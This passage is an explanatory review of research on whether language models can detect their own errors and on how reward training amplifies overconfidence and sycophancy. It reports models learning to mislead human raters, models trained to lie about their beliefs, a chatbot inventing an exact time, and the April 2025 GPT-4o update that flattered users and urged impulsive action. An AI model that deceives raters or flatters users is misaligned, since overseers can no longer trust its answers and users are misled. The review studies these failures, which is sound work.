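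However, each of these cuts left most ratings unchanged. With a longer prompt, separating the last token from the newline had no detectable effect. The researchers think the information in that case travels through the hundred or more tokens in between. They describe the newline as the dominant route rather than the only one, but even "dominant" may be too strong given how many ratings stayed the same.

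Two further results support the view that this confidence is second-order. Six measures based on the answer's log-probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the newline explained 38%. Interventions on the state that produces the answer's first token had no effect on the rating. So the rating isn't simply a readout of the signal that picked the answer. But it may not reflect an evaluation of truth, because a sense that a name commonly goes with a question would also arise after the answer and differ from its log-probability.

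### Two sums at once

With arithmetic problems, researchers can search a model's hidden states for the right answer as well as for a sign that the given answer is wrong. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B three-digit additions such as 327 + 471. They read its hidden states at the equals sign, just before it produced the first digit of the result. They balanced the data so that the model got this digit wrong in half of the 800 sums.

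In the last few layers, a probe could identify the digit that the model was about to produce about 92% of the time. Another probe, trained on the same internal states, could identify the correct digit more than 90% of the time. The model's own digit was correct on only half of the sums, so the states must contain information about both digits. The researchers could detect most errors before the model made them, either by checking whether the two probes disagreed or by training a single probe to predict whether the model was right. Most of these detectors were over 90% accurate, compared with a 50% baseline.

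The probe might be doing the addition itself, with the model supplying only the two numbers. Sun and colleagues tested this by probing an early layer, where they could already read nearly all the digits of the two numbers, most of them almost perfectly. If the probe could add, it should have found the correct result there too, but it succeeded only in the deeper layers. This is evidence that the probe isn't doing the addition, but it doesn't rule it out, because the later layers may hold the numbers in a form that makes them easier to add. Sun and colleagues suggest that the probe sharpens partial and noisy information about the result, which the model fails to turn into the right output.

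The detectors also worked on word problems that the model solved in steps, each written as an equation. Their accuracy was between 80% and 90%, and detectors trained only on bare sums reached about 85%. The researchers then used a detector to prompt corrections. It flagged 200 steps, of which 178 were wrong, and the software told the model that each flagged step looked suspicious and had it redo the sum. This fixed 11.8% of the errors and changed no correct answers. A probe could usually read the correct first digit in these steps, but the model seldom produced the correct number even after the software had flagged the error.

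### Checking by matching digits

This failure may occur because the part of a network that checks a sum doesn't have access to the part that computes it. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studied four models with between 1.5 and 3.8 billion weights. Each model was shown a short worked solution and had to complete a statement about whether the solution was valid. In one kind of error, the final answer contradicted the working, for example "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." On such errors, the weakest model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, correctly classified both the flawed solution and its correct counterpart in about 60% of pairs, while a version of it specialised for mathematics did so in nearly 99%.

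The researchers used an approximate form of activation patching to find the connections responsible. Many ran through attention heads, the components of a layer that fetch information from earlier tokens. Some of these heads, which Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads, responded strongly when the digits in the equation matched the digits in the final answer. They compare the two written numbers, and their response does not depend on whether 5 and 8 make 13.

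If the models rely on these heads, they should miss an error that appears in both places, and they often did. With errors such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", Qwen-2.5-1.5B classified only about 12% of the pairs correctly, because it labelled most of the flawed solutions valid. The other three models also had serious difficulty. Yet all four could complete the equation correctly every time. When Bertolazzi and colleagues replaced the activations of six consistency heads with those from a run in which the two numbers disagreed, Qwen-2.5-1.5B detected far more of the repeated errors.

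The network compares digits in its middle layers, but a probe could read the correct sum only in higher layers. Information from an earlier token can reach later tokens only in layers above the one where it was computed, so the correct sum is available too late for the comparison. To test this explanation, the researchers added the hidden state from layer 22 back in at layer 1. They report that this improved the detection of repeated errors by around 81%, with little harm to the detection of ordinary ones.

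These heads are a clear example of an internal signal that varies with wrongness and affects the model's verdict without tracking wrongness itself. On solutions where any error creates a mismatch, comparing digits gives the same result as checking the sum, so a researcher who tested only such solutions might conclude that the model knew when the arithmetic was wrong. The experiments covered only additions of two single digits in small models, and larger models may well check sums differently. Nobody has identified an equivalent of the digit comparison for the open-ended trivia used in the DeepMind study, but we can't assume that none exists.

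### Signs of failure before there is an answer

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a probe can predict whether a model's program will pass its tests from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Success rate tends to vary with prompt length, so the researchers also removed the part of each hidden state that prompt length could explain linearly. Since no program exists when the probe is applied, the hidden state can indicate that the task is one on which the model tends to fail, but it can't be a judgement that a particular answer is mistaken.

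A model's confidence may not even be specific to that model. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) collected yes-or-no confidence judgements from 20 leading models on six sets of test questions and checked whether models that differed in confidence also differed in performance. Once they removed the questions on which all the models agreed, the relationship collapsed. Confidence mostly reflected how hard a question was for models in general. The apparent exception was mathematics, where the reasoning models were trying to solve the problems before stating their confidence. These judgements concerned the ability to answer a question, so the result doesn't conflict with Gemma's behaviour after it had answered.

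*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) examines the stage after a model has begun to reason but before it states an answer. The model was Ouro-RLTT, which has 2.6 billion weights and runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. Its task was to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown, given a few facts and rules. Kirin's earlier probe had read the hidden states up to the line where the model gave its final answer. In an audit of one set of questions, 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so the probe could have been assessing a finished answer.

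The new test used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and only where those tokens contained no answer. A probe on the hidden states predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. The log-probabilities of the same tokens gave 0.515, which is close to guessing. Question difficulty accounted for much of this gap. On 1,164 further questions, the log-probabilities combined with simple facts about each question, such as the number of steps in its proof, gave 0.681, and the hidden states alone gave 0.683. Using both gave 0.734, but the improvement was within the margin of error.

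Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question holds difficulty constant. In 73 such pairs, the probe gave the right answer the higher score 74% of the time, so its scores reflected more than the difficulty of the question. They may have reflected how soon each answer reached its conclusion, since the wrong answer concluded sooner in most pairs. Across all 237 pairs of this kind, the probe scored the right answer higher 76% of the time when the wrong answer concluded sooner and 52% of the time otherwise.

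The main reservation about this result is that haste can be visible in the text itself. Kirin trained a separate language model, DeBERTa, to predict correctness from the text of the question and the same 48 tokens. It scored 0.770, level with the probe. That comparison is fragile, because DeBERTa's score dropped to 0.523 when Kirin judged each response by the first final answer it gave rather than the last. On the second set of questions, though, DeBERTa again did about as well as the probe at choosing between two answers to the same question. A hidden state has to represent the text written so far, so a probe can succeed by detecting signs of trouble that a careful reader could also find in the text, even if the model has no separate internal record of an error.

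This is a single-author preprint on one small and unusual model, and the within-question comparison was inconclusive when tested on school maths problems and on a sibling model. Kirin also found that the probe helped to decide which finished answers to withhold, but steering the model along directions taken from probes did not improve its answers, and neither did giving it extra passes through its layers on questions the probe marked as hard.

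## What the internal signals track

A probe that separates right answers from wrong ones may be detecting something other than truth. Right answers tend to come from easier questions and sound more plausible than wrong ones. They are also more often based on something the model learned about the subject, and the model is more inclined to endorse them. These properties usually accompany truth, so to find out what a probe detects, researchers have to test it on exceptions, such as false answers that the model recalls easily or true ones that it rejects.

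### Difficulty and self-knowledge

The features that make a question hard are mostly apparent to any reader, so a probe that only detects difficulty should work about as well on the hidden states of a different model reading the same question. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to test whether a model's hidden states contain private information, called privileged knowledge, about whether its answer will be right.

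Researchers gave factual and mathematical questions to three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. To predict whether each model would answer correctly, they trained separate probes on its own hidden states at the end of the question and on the other models' states at the same point. On the full test sets, only Gemma's answers were predicted better from its own states, and only slightly and on factual questions.

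However, any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so a probe on Llama's states could predict Qwen's success by detecting whether Llama would succeed. The researchers therefore compared the same probes on only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. Probes on a model's own states did better on all three sets of factual questions, but the advantage was small, closing about 5% of the gap between the best rival probe and a perfect score. There was still no advantage on mathematics.

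This choice of questions may exaggerate even the small advantage. If Llama is right and Qwen is wrong, anything in Llama's states that indicates Llama's own success will mislead a probe that uses them to predict Qwen's. Part of the gap may therefore come from that probe doing badly. This could only happen if Llama's states contained something specific to Llama, so the result still supports some privileged knowledge, but how much is uncertain. The mathematical result is more convincing because the other models' states predicted success as well as the model's own, despite this handicap.

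The factual advantage appeared only from about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the layers, which fits the idea that it reflects retrieval from memory. When Ashuach and colleagues cut the questions down to their names and nouns, the probes kept a substantial part of their accuracy on factual questions. They may have been detecting how familiar the model was with the people and things in the question rather than whether its answer was true.

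### Recall without truth

Barack Obama lived and worked in Chicago before he became president, so the two names often appear together. A model asked where he was born may follow this association and answer "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that the model's internal states during such an error resemble those during true recall. Their example of a true answer, that Obama studied in Chicago, is an error of the same kind, because he taught there but did not study there.

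One study had Llama-3-8B complete 12,293 factual prompts and sorted its wrong answers by how heavily they depended on what the model had learned about the subject. To measure this, the researchers blocked attention from the tokens that name the subject, such as "Barack Obama", and recorded how far the model's output probabilities shifted. They called a wrong answer associated if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. An unassociated error might be naming Portland as the birthplace of someone the model has learned nothing about. The model gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

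A probe on the last token's hidden state separated the unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but the AUROC for the associated errors was only 0.69. Using the probability of the answer instead gave 0.86 for the unassociated errors and 0.49, about chance, for the associated ones.

The hidden states suggest why. When the model answered correctly, the layer 25 states at the last token of different prompts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 (1 means that two states point in the same direction and 0 that they are perpendicular). The similarity was just as low for associated errors. For unassociated errors it stayed at about 0.5, because little information about the subject had reached the last token and the states mostly reflected the wording that the prompts shared. A probe can easily detect whether information about the subject has arrived, but that information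 arrives both when the model answers correctly ("Honolulu") and when it makes an associated error ("Chicago").

Some of this similarity results from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors, since they used attention to the subject to define the associated ones. They acknowledge this, and found the same pattern when they corrupted the subject's hidden states instead. An AUROC of 0.69 is also well above guessing, so there may be a weak signal of truth. Cheang and colleagues traced the computation only up to the point where the model produces its answer. A later check, like the one the DeepMind researchers found at the newline after Gemma's answers, might detect errors better.

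Training the model to refuse had the same limit. After training on unassociated errors, Llama refused 82% of new prompts that led to such errors but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. Training on associated errors raised the 28% to only 33%. Associated errors made up 14% of answers about the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views and 1% of answers about those with the fewest, so the errors that are hardest to detect are more common on the topics that people look up most.

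### When the right answer is there too

A model that says Obama was born in Chicago may also have learned that he was born in Honolulu. If both answers are present in its hidden states, it might be able to detect the error. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) put 500 factual questions to eight models with 1 to 8 billion weights and checked whether the right answer was present in the hidden states when a model answered wrongly. They applied each model's final output step to hidden states from its middle layers, a technique called the logit lens, which gives each token a score at that stage. They counted the right answer as readable if its first token scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight answers to other questions of the same type, such as other people's birthplaces.

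The right answer was readable in 23% to 42% of the failures, depending on the model. Two other decoding methods gave 33% to 43% and 27% to 31%, and all three agreed on 10% to 16%. A control probe trained on randomly chosen "right" answers passed 10% to 15% of the failures, close to the 11% expected from picking one of nine candidates at random. So the network contained evidence for the right answer in a sizeable minority of errors.

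But Ruscio and Thompson knew which token to look for. The score for "Honolulu" in a middle layer is one among thousands, and the experiment does not show that anything in the model marks it as the right one. The readable failures were not near misses, either. When the researchers raised the support for the right answer in the final hidden state to the level typical of correct answers, they corrected the first token in 83% to 92% of all failures. This worked less often for readable failures than for unreadable ones that had started from a similar margin, though they call this comparison provisional. They also warn against treating readability as a belief.

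In one study, a model answered some questions correctly with one prompt format but failed with another. Copying the successful run's hidden state into the failing run, at the input to the late layers, corrected the first token in 56% to 89% of cases. Copying a state from a different question corrected it in only 0% to 12%. This matters for self-correction because the model had the knowledge to answer in these cases, and a second attempt in a different format could have exposed the error.

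### Plausible answers

Gemma's judgments of false answers varied with the answers' plausibility. A drastic way to separate plausibility from truth is to give a probe the answer without the question. "Columbia" correctly names the capital of South Carolina but not that of North Carolina, and a probe given only that word has no information about which state the question was about.

In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models of up to 70 billion weights. They trained probes to detect false answers from hidden states, then blocked all later tokens from attending to the question's key words, such as "capital" and "South Carolina". The probe's prediction changed for some answers, which they called question-anchored, and stayed the same for the rest, which they called answer-anchored. When they ran the model on the answer alone, without the question, the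 predictions for answer-anchored cases still hardly changed.

The researchers also kept correct answers but replaced the subject of each question with one from another question, which would usually make the answer wrong. The probe changed its prediction much less often for answer-anchored cases. In these cases it can't have been comparing the answer with the question. It may have been responding to how plausible the answer sounded, but some answers were full sentences making claims that the model could assess without the question, such as one adding that Columbia houses the South Carolina State House.

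Question-anchored answers were more accurate and about better-known subjects, while answer-anchored ones tended to be about obscure subjects. Luo and colleagues infer that the model uses the question when it has the relevant knowledge and otherwise relies on patterns in its own answer. Some of this result might come from the definitions. If blocking the question pushes the probe towards "false", the predictions that change will mostly be those that started as "true", and these answers are more likely to be accurate and about familiar subjects. A signal can also depend on the question without tracking truth, as the association between Obama and Chicago does.

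### The model's own verdict

The signals in Gemma's newline state predicted its verdict on an answer much better than they predicted whether the answer was right. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) asked whether this is true of correctness probes in general. A model may work out 14 × 14 as 197 and judge that answer correct, or it may give the right answer, 196, and judge it wrong. A probe that tracks whether answers are right should score 196 higher than 197 in these cases, and a probe that tracks the model's verdict should do the reverse.

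Lu gave maths problems and questions about film actors to four models with up to 14 billion weights, and sampled eight answers to each question. For each question with both right and wrong answers, Lu picked one of each and asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct. The main analysis included only pairs where the model gave a confident verdict on both answers. Lu took the hidden states from the last token of the answer, before the request for a verdict.

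The simplest correctness direction is the average hidden state of right answers minus the average for wrong ones. Lu computed it on one subject, maths or films, without using the verdicts, then tested it only on answers from the other subject where the verdict conflicted with the truth. In all eight tests, the direction tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.87.

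To see what remains when the verdict is held fixed, Lu compared right and wrong answers that had received the same verdict. Write *m* for an average hidden state, R or W for right or wrong answers, and E or N for endorsed or not endorsed. The two directions are

correctness = ½[(*m*_RE − *m*_WE) + (*m*_RN − *m*_WN)]

verdict = ½[(*m*_RE − *m*_RN) + (*m*_WE − *m*_WN)].

The two directions sum to *m*_RE − *m*_WN, the difference between right answers that the model endorsed and wrong answers that it rejected. A probe trained mostly on these two groups can't distinguish the directions.

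The verdict direction carried over between maths and films in every model, predicting the verdict on the conflicting answers with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction predicted truth with AUROCs from 0.17 to 0.44, which is worse than guessing. Even within a single subject, it beat guessing in only one of eight cases, Llama on maths.

A model may endorse its right answers more firmly than its wrong ones. The difference between endorsed right answers and endorsed wrong ones would then partly reflect endorsement, which favours the wrong answer whenever verdict and truth conflict. Scores below 0.5 therefore don't mean that the models have a reversed truth signal. This would also explain why, in Lu's data, scores along the correctness direction varied more with the verdict than with correctness.

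The study covers only confident verdicts on questions that a model sometimes gets right, and only directions computed from averages. A more flexible probe trained for a single task might find more. Lu also notes that the verdict may depend on familiarity or fluency, so a probe that detects the verdict could be indirectly detecting recall or plausibility.

### Whether truth has one direction

If a model represented truth in general, a probe trained on one kind of question should also work on others. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven sets of questions and tested each probe on the other sets. Probes trained on general-knowledge questions worked on the other general-knowledge sets. Probes for biology and mathematics mostly failed on other sets, and training on a mixture of all the other tasks did not solve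 the problem.

They also compared the directions the probes had learned. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which they describe as nearly orthogonal. That is too strong, because two random directions in the 3,584-dimensional hidden states of their main model would typically have a similarity of about ±0.02. Many of the probes may share something, though too little for one to replace another. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) found lower similarities in five models between directions for school science, biology and popular misconceptions, with none above 0.31 and most below 0.17.

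In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell tried to build a lie detector by training a classifier on a model's hidden states for true and false statements, and found that it also worked on subjects absent from its training data. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) objected that such probes fail to identify what a model believes. According to Azizian and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment and found that accuracy fell by roughly 20% when they introduced negations. "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" contains the same pair of names as the true statement, so a probe that detects this familiar pair will accept it as true.

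One reply to the objection about negation is that the probes' training data were too narrow. Marks and Tegmark (2024) added negated statements and found that this helped, although their probes still did not transfer well to some other sets of statements. Bao and colleagues (2025) found truth directions that still worked after logical changes to a statement and carried over to question answering. These results weaken the objection, but they don't settle what the probes measure, because Lu's verdict direction also transferred well, and it favoured false answers that the model endorsed.

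*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to believe one thing and say another, with the beliefs verified from the models' written reasoning. When models were simply prompted to lie, detectors based on hidden states or log-probabilities had worked better on more capable models, but they performed much worse on the 13 trained models. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still performed well, partly because Cooney had selected for beliefs that were visible there. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

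### Directions that reverse during a conversation

What a direction tracks may change even when the questions stay the same. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. After they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers, the probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones. The probe apparently tracked the answer that the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one.

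The researchers retrained the probe with opposite-day examples included, so that it had to find something that this trick left unchanged. They then tested it on longer conversations. In one, the model's side of the conversation described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually claimed that the model was a god. The probe's scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but its scores for questions on the conversation's topic reversed. The true and false answers to those questions remained separate, whereas added noise alone would have made them hard to separate.

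Replaying conversations written by another model was enough to cause the reversal in Gemma. A science-fiction story clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model represents what is true for the role it is playing. If so, a probe that correctly identifies errors at the start of a conversation may later classify the same errors as correct.

### A popular misconception

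The earlier model, whose training text mostly named Sydney as the capital of Australia, might answer "Sydney", while another model might make up a birthday for a stranger. In these two cases, the candidate signals would indicate roughly the following.

| What the signal tracks | The invented birthday | "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Probably wrong, since models seldom know strangers' birthdays | Probably right, since models usually know capitals |
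| Recall | Probably wrong, since the model has learned almost nothing about the person | Probably right, since the association is strong |
| Plausibility | Probably right, since any date will fit | Probably right, since Sydney is a large Australian city |
| The model's verdict | Uncertain | Probably right |
| Truth | Wrong | Wrong |

A model could often notice the invented birthday even without a signal of truth, because weak recall is a good reason for doubt. With "Sydney", all the signals except truth favour the answer, and the experiments give little reason to think that models have a general signal of truth to counter them.

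The model might still detect the error if it had also learned facts that conflict with it. For example, its training text may have placed Australia's parliament and the foreign embassies in Canberra. Working through these facts could reveal the contradiction, as could a differently worded question that leads the model to answer "Canberra".

A model could not notice an error from within if the falsehood agrees with everything else it has learned and it repeats that falsehood however the question is phrased. The correction has to come from outside, for instance from an atlas or a user who objects. But a model that changes its answer when users object can also abandon correct answers, and in experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, a few turns of conversation were enough to reverse the internal signal as well.

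## What human feedback and other rewards teach a model to prefer

A model needs outside correction to fix an error that is consistent with everything else it has learned, and post-training supplies a lot of it. If most of the people who compare answers know that Canberra is the capital of Australia, training on their feedback can correct a model that learned a different answer in pretraining. But a rater can only choose the answer that seems better to her, so the truth affects training only when it affects her choice. How much this matters depends on how training uses the raters' choices, which two short formulas describe.

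### From comparisons to a reward

Suppose raters see the question about Australia's capital with two answers, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and "I believe it's Canberra, but I'm not certain". Each rater picks the one she prefers, and the reward model has to turn such choices into a number for each answer. Developers usually train it with the Bradley-Terry rule, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise comparison. If the answers have rewards *r*_A and *r*_B, then

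chance that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

This is the logistic function of the difference between the rewards. Equal rewards give a chance of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding 5 to every reward would leave all the probabilities the same, because the formula uses only the difference. The reward model's loss is −ln of the probability the formula gave to the rater's actual choice, so it works like the pretraining loss, with choices in place of tokens.

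If 60% of raters prefer the confident wrong answer, the difference in reward that reproduces their choices is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, in favour of "Sydney". The number doesn't record their reasons. Some may share the misconception, some may not know the answer and pick the more confident one, and others may dislike hedging.

Few real comparisons have enough raters to produce a percentage like this. The reward model generalises from choices about many questions, so it can learn that confident answers tend to win and apply this to questions no rater has seen.

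### From a reward to new probabilities

The next stage changes the language model so that its answers score well. Developers don't usually maximise the reward alone, because the model could then drift far from sensible text in pursuit of a high score. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier probabilities and maximise

average reward − λ × KL.

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the answers that the new model gives. It is zero if the probabilities have not changed. The number λ sets how heavily training penalises change, so a small λ means aggressive optimisation.

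At the best balance, shifting a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. This requires the reward minus λ ln(new/old) to be the same for every answer. Solving for the new probability gives a standard result, on which Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, builds an economic analysis of human feedback training:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / λ) / Z,

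where Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the model is equally likely to give either answer about Australia before training, and λ is 0.1. The wrong answer's reward is 0.405 higher, so training multiplies its odds by exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58, and the model then names Sydney 98.3% of the time. If "Canberra" has a reward of 0, the trained model's average reward minus the penalty is 0.338, compared with 0.203 for the original model and 0.336 for a model that always names Sydney.

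With λ at 1, the odds would have been 1.5 to 1, matching the raters' 60:40 split. The stronger optimisation turned a narrow majority into near-certainty. Real training only approximates the formula, and the effect of λ depends on the scale of the rewards. Still, this may partly explain why Nakkiran and colleagues found that models were often overconfident after post-training. The 98.3% depends on how many raters preferred an answer and how strongly training optimised for reward, not on how often such answers are right.

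Developers normally deploy a chatbot without its reward model. Like the pretraining loss, the reward model shapes the weights during training but isn't used when the chatbot answers. Gans contrasts this with a design that leaves the language model unchanged, draws several answers to each question and uses a scoring model to choose among them. The combined system does contain a standard that its answers can fail to meet, but that standard is in a second network and still comes from whoever trained the scorer.

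### Which of the raters' errors survive

Optimisation doesn't amplify every kind of error. Suppose all the raters know the capital and judge only by truth, but each picks the wrong answer 30% of the time through haste. The right answer then wins 70% of comparisons, its reward is 0.847 higher, and at λ = 0.1 the odds end up at about 4,800 to 1 in its favour. The model becomes far more reliable than any of the raters. This process can't remove an error that most raters share, or a preference that most of them have for something other than truth.

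DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues that raters prefer confident, complete and polite answers and mark down admissions of ignorance. In one example, a user asked a commercial chatbot for the time in Tokyo, and it gave a time to the minute, though it had no clock. When the user pointed this out, it apologised and said it should not have given a specific time. DeVilling blames the training for the first reply, since an exact time looks more helpful than a refusal. The apology could have the same source, because raters also like a gracious admission of error, so it is poor evidence that the model had registered a mistake.

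DeVilling compares this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech produced without regard to whether it is true, and describes the reward as one in which "truth carries no gradient". That goes too far, because if raters prefer true answers even slightly, other things being equal, true answers earn a higher reward. The hasty raters above show that a modest preference can have a large effect. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which training on human feedback made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. DeVilling gives an argument and some examples but doesn't measure what raters prefer.

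DeVilling's narrower point is more convincing. If a model words every reply as "The answer is X", readers cannot tell its doubtful answers from its certain ones, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Raters compare replies, so calibration affects the model's reward only if the wording reflects it.

Human feedback also depends on which errors raters can detect, and training may change the kinds of error they face. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes each to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems. After training on human feedback, the models were better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems.

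The models in that study are now several generations old, but the result doesn't depend on anything peculiar to them or on a model intending to mislead anyone. Raters give a low reward to wrong answers they can spot, but reward the ones they can't spot about as much as right answers. Training therefore removes the obvious errors first and leaves the ones people tend to miss.

### A useful reward pushed too far

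Gans gives a numerical example in which the same reward first improves a model's answers and then makes them worse. The model can give three answers to a question, each with an acceptability, meaning the probability that it is a good answer, and a score on an irrelevant feature that raters like, such as a confident tone. The reward is 0.6 times the acceptability plus 0.4 times the irrelevant score.

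| Answer | Starting probability | Acceptability | Irrelevant feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

At the start, the mean acceptability is 0.743. The worst answer has the highest reward, by a margin of 0.02, but it is so rare that a developer who sampled a few dozen answers could easily miss it. The reward also looks trustworthy, since its correlation with acceptability over the model's own answers is 0.88. With these numbers, the formula gives the following results.

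| λ | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Mean acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77.1% | 19.0% | 3.8% | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 91.7% | 1.7% | 6.6% | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 76.8% | 0.0% | 23.2% | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31.0% | 0.0% | 69.0% | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.400 |

Moderate optimisation mostly moves probability from the second answer to the first, which is an improvement. Once the second answer has almost no probability left, further optimisation can exploit only the 0.02 difference between the first and the third. Mean acceptability drops below its starting value when λ is less than about 0.008, and it approaches 0.4 as λ approaches zero.

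The average reward meanwhile rises throughout, from 0.552 to 0.64, so a developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress. Gans proves that training never makes the answers worse on average if the reward exactly equals acceptability. With an imperfect reward, the outcome can depend on answers that were very rare before training.

### When feedback makes a model more agreeable

Agreement with the user is the best-studied feature of this kind. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out exactly when training on human preferences increases it. They consider questions in which the user has signalled a false belief, such as "I think it's Sydney". Let *p* be the share of the model's answers that agree with the user before training, and sort the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct. Let *M*_agree be the average of exp(reward/λ)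 over the agreeing answers and *M*_correct the same average over the correcting ones. Then

change in the share that agree = *p*(1 − *p*)(*M*_agree − *M*_correct) / Z,

where Z is again the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Sycophancy on a question grows exactly when *M*_agree is larger than *M*_correct. Put more generally, it grows when agreement and exp(reward/λ) have a positive covariance over the answers that the model gave before training.

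Suppose the model initially agrees 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer has a reward 0.405 higher than every correcting one. The share of answers that agree then rises to 39% with λ at 1 and to 96% with λ at 0.1.

When optimisation is weak, the condition reduces to a comparison of average rewards. Strong optimisation favours the best-scoring answers in each group, which can give a different result. For example, suppose correcting answers all have a reward of 0.2, while nine in ten agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and the tenth, which is unusually charming, has a reward of 1. The average reward for agreeing is then 0.1. With weak optimisation (λ = 1), training makes a model that started at 50% very slightly less sycophantic. With stronger optimisation (λ = 0.1), training favours the charming answer so heavily that the model agrees more than 99% of the time.

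A model that is already confident of the facts is safe only under moderate optimisation. Shapira and colleagues remark that such a model is safe because *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero, but in the earlier example with λ at 0.1, a model that agrees 1% of the time would still end up agreeing 37% of the time.

The reward's lean towards agreement comes from the raters and depends on the average log-odds with which they prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. A simple majority for agreement isn't enough to produce it. If an agreeing answer beats nine corrections by 60% to 40% and loses to a tenth by 99% to 1%, raters choose agreement 54% of the time overall. But their strong preference for the tenth correction brings the average log-odds down to −0.09, so the reward is higher on average for correcting.

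Raters might favour answers that agree with the user because agreeing seems kinder, even when they know the user is wrong, or because they share the user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, but they haven't tested this.

Researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, or had the user dispute the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each question they generated 64 answers that gave in to the user and 64 that held to the facts, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the answers that gave in had the higher average reward. The share was slightly higher when the user disputed an answer than when the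 user suggested a wrong one.

If a user wrongly objects to a correct answer and the reward model gives a high score to a reply that backs down, training teaches the chatbot to say "I made a mistake" when it hasn't made one. The chatbot learns to say this in response to the user's tone, whether or not its answer was right.

On most questions, though, the reward models gave factual answers a higher average reward than answers that agreed with the user, so optimisation should reduce sycophancy there. The researchers tested this by drawing several answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had the higher average reward and fell on the others. The model was also more sycophantic overall after human feedback training than before it. The theory requires average rewards over the model's natural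 answers, but the researchers measured them over answers they had instructed the model to slant one way or the other, and the two averages may differ. The experiment still supports the predicted direction of change.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts λ ln(*M*_agree/*M*_correct) from the reward of agreeing answers whenever that amount is positive. In the simple example the amount is 0.405, which exactly cancels the raters' preference. But the correction applies only where the user's belief is false, so whoever runs the training must already know which beliefs are false.

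### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a public failure of this kind with GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update released on 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

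OpenAI said in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that training had given too much influence to users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings. Shapira and colleagues expect the most sycophancy when the person rating an answer also wrote the question, as is usually the case with these ratings. This one incident can't confirm their conjecture, because OpenAI didn't compare the ratings with independent ones on the same answers.

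Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's "Spec", the document describing how its models should behave, already had a whole section on avoiding sycophancy. Such a document affects a model's weights only through the examples and rewards that developers base on it. If those favour different behaviour, the model learns that behaviour instead.

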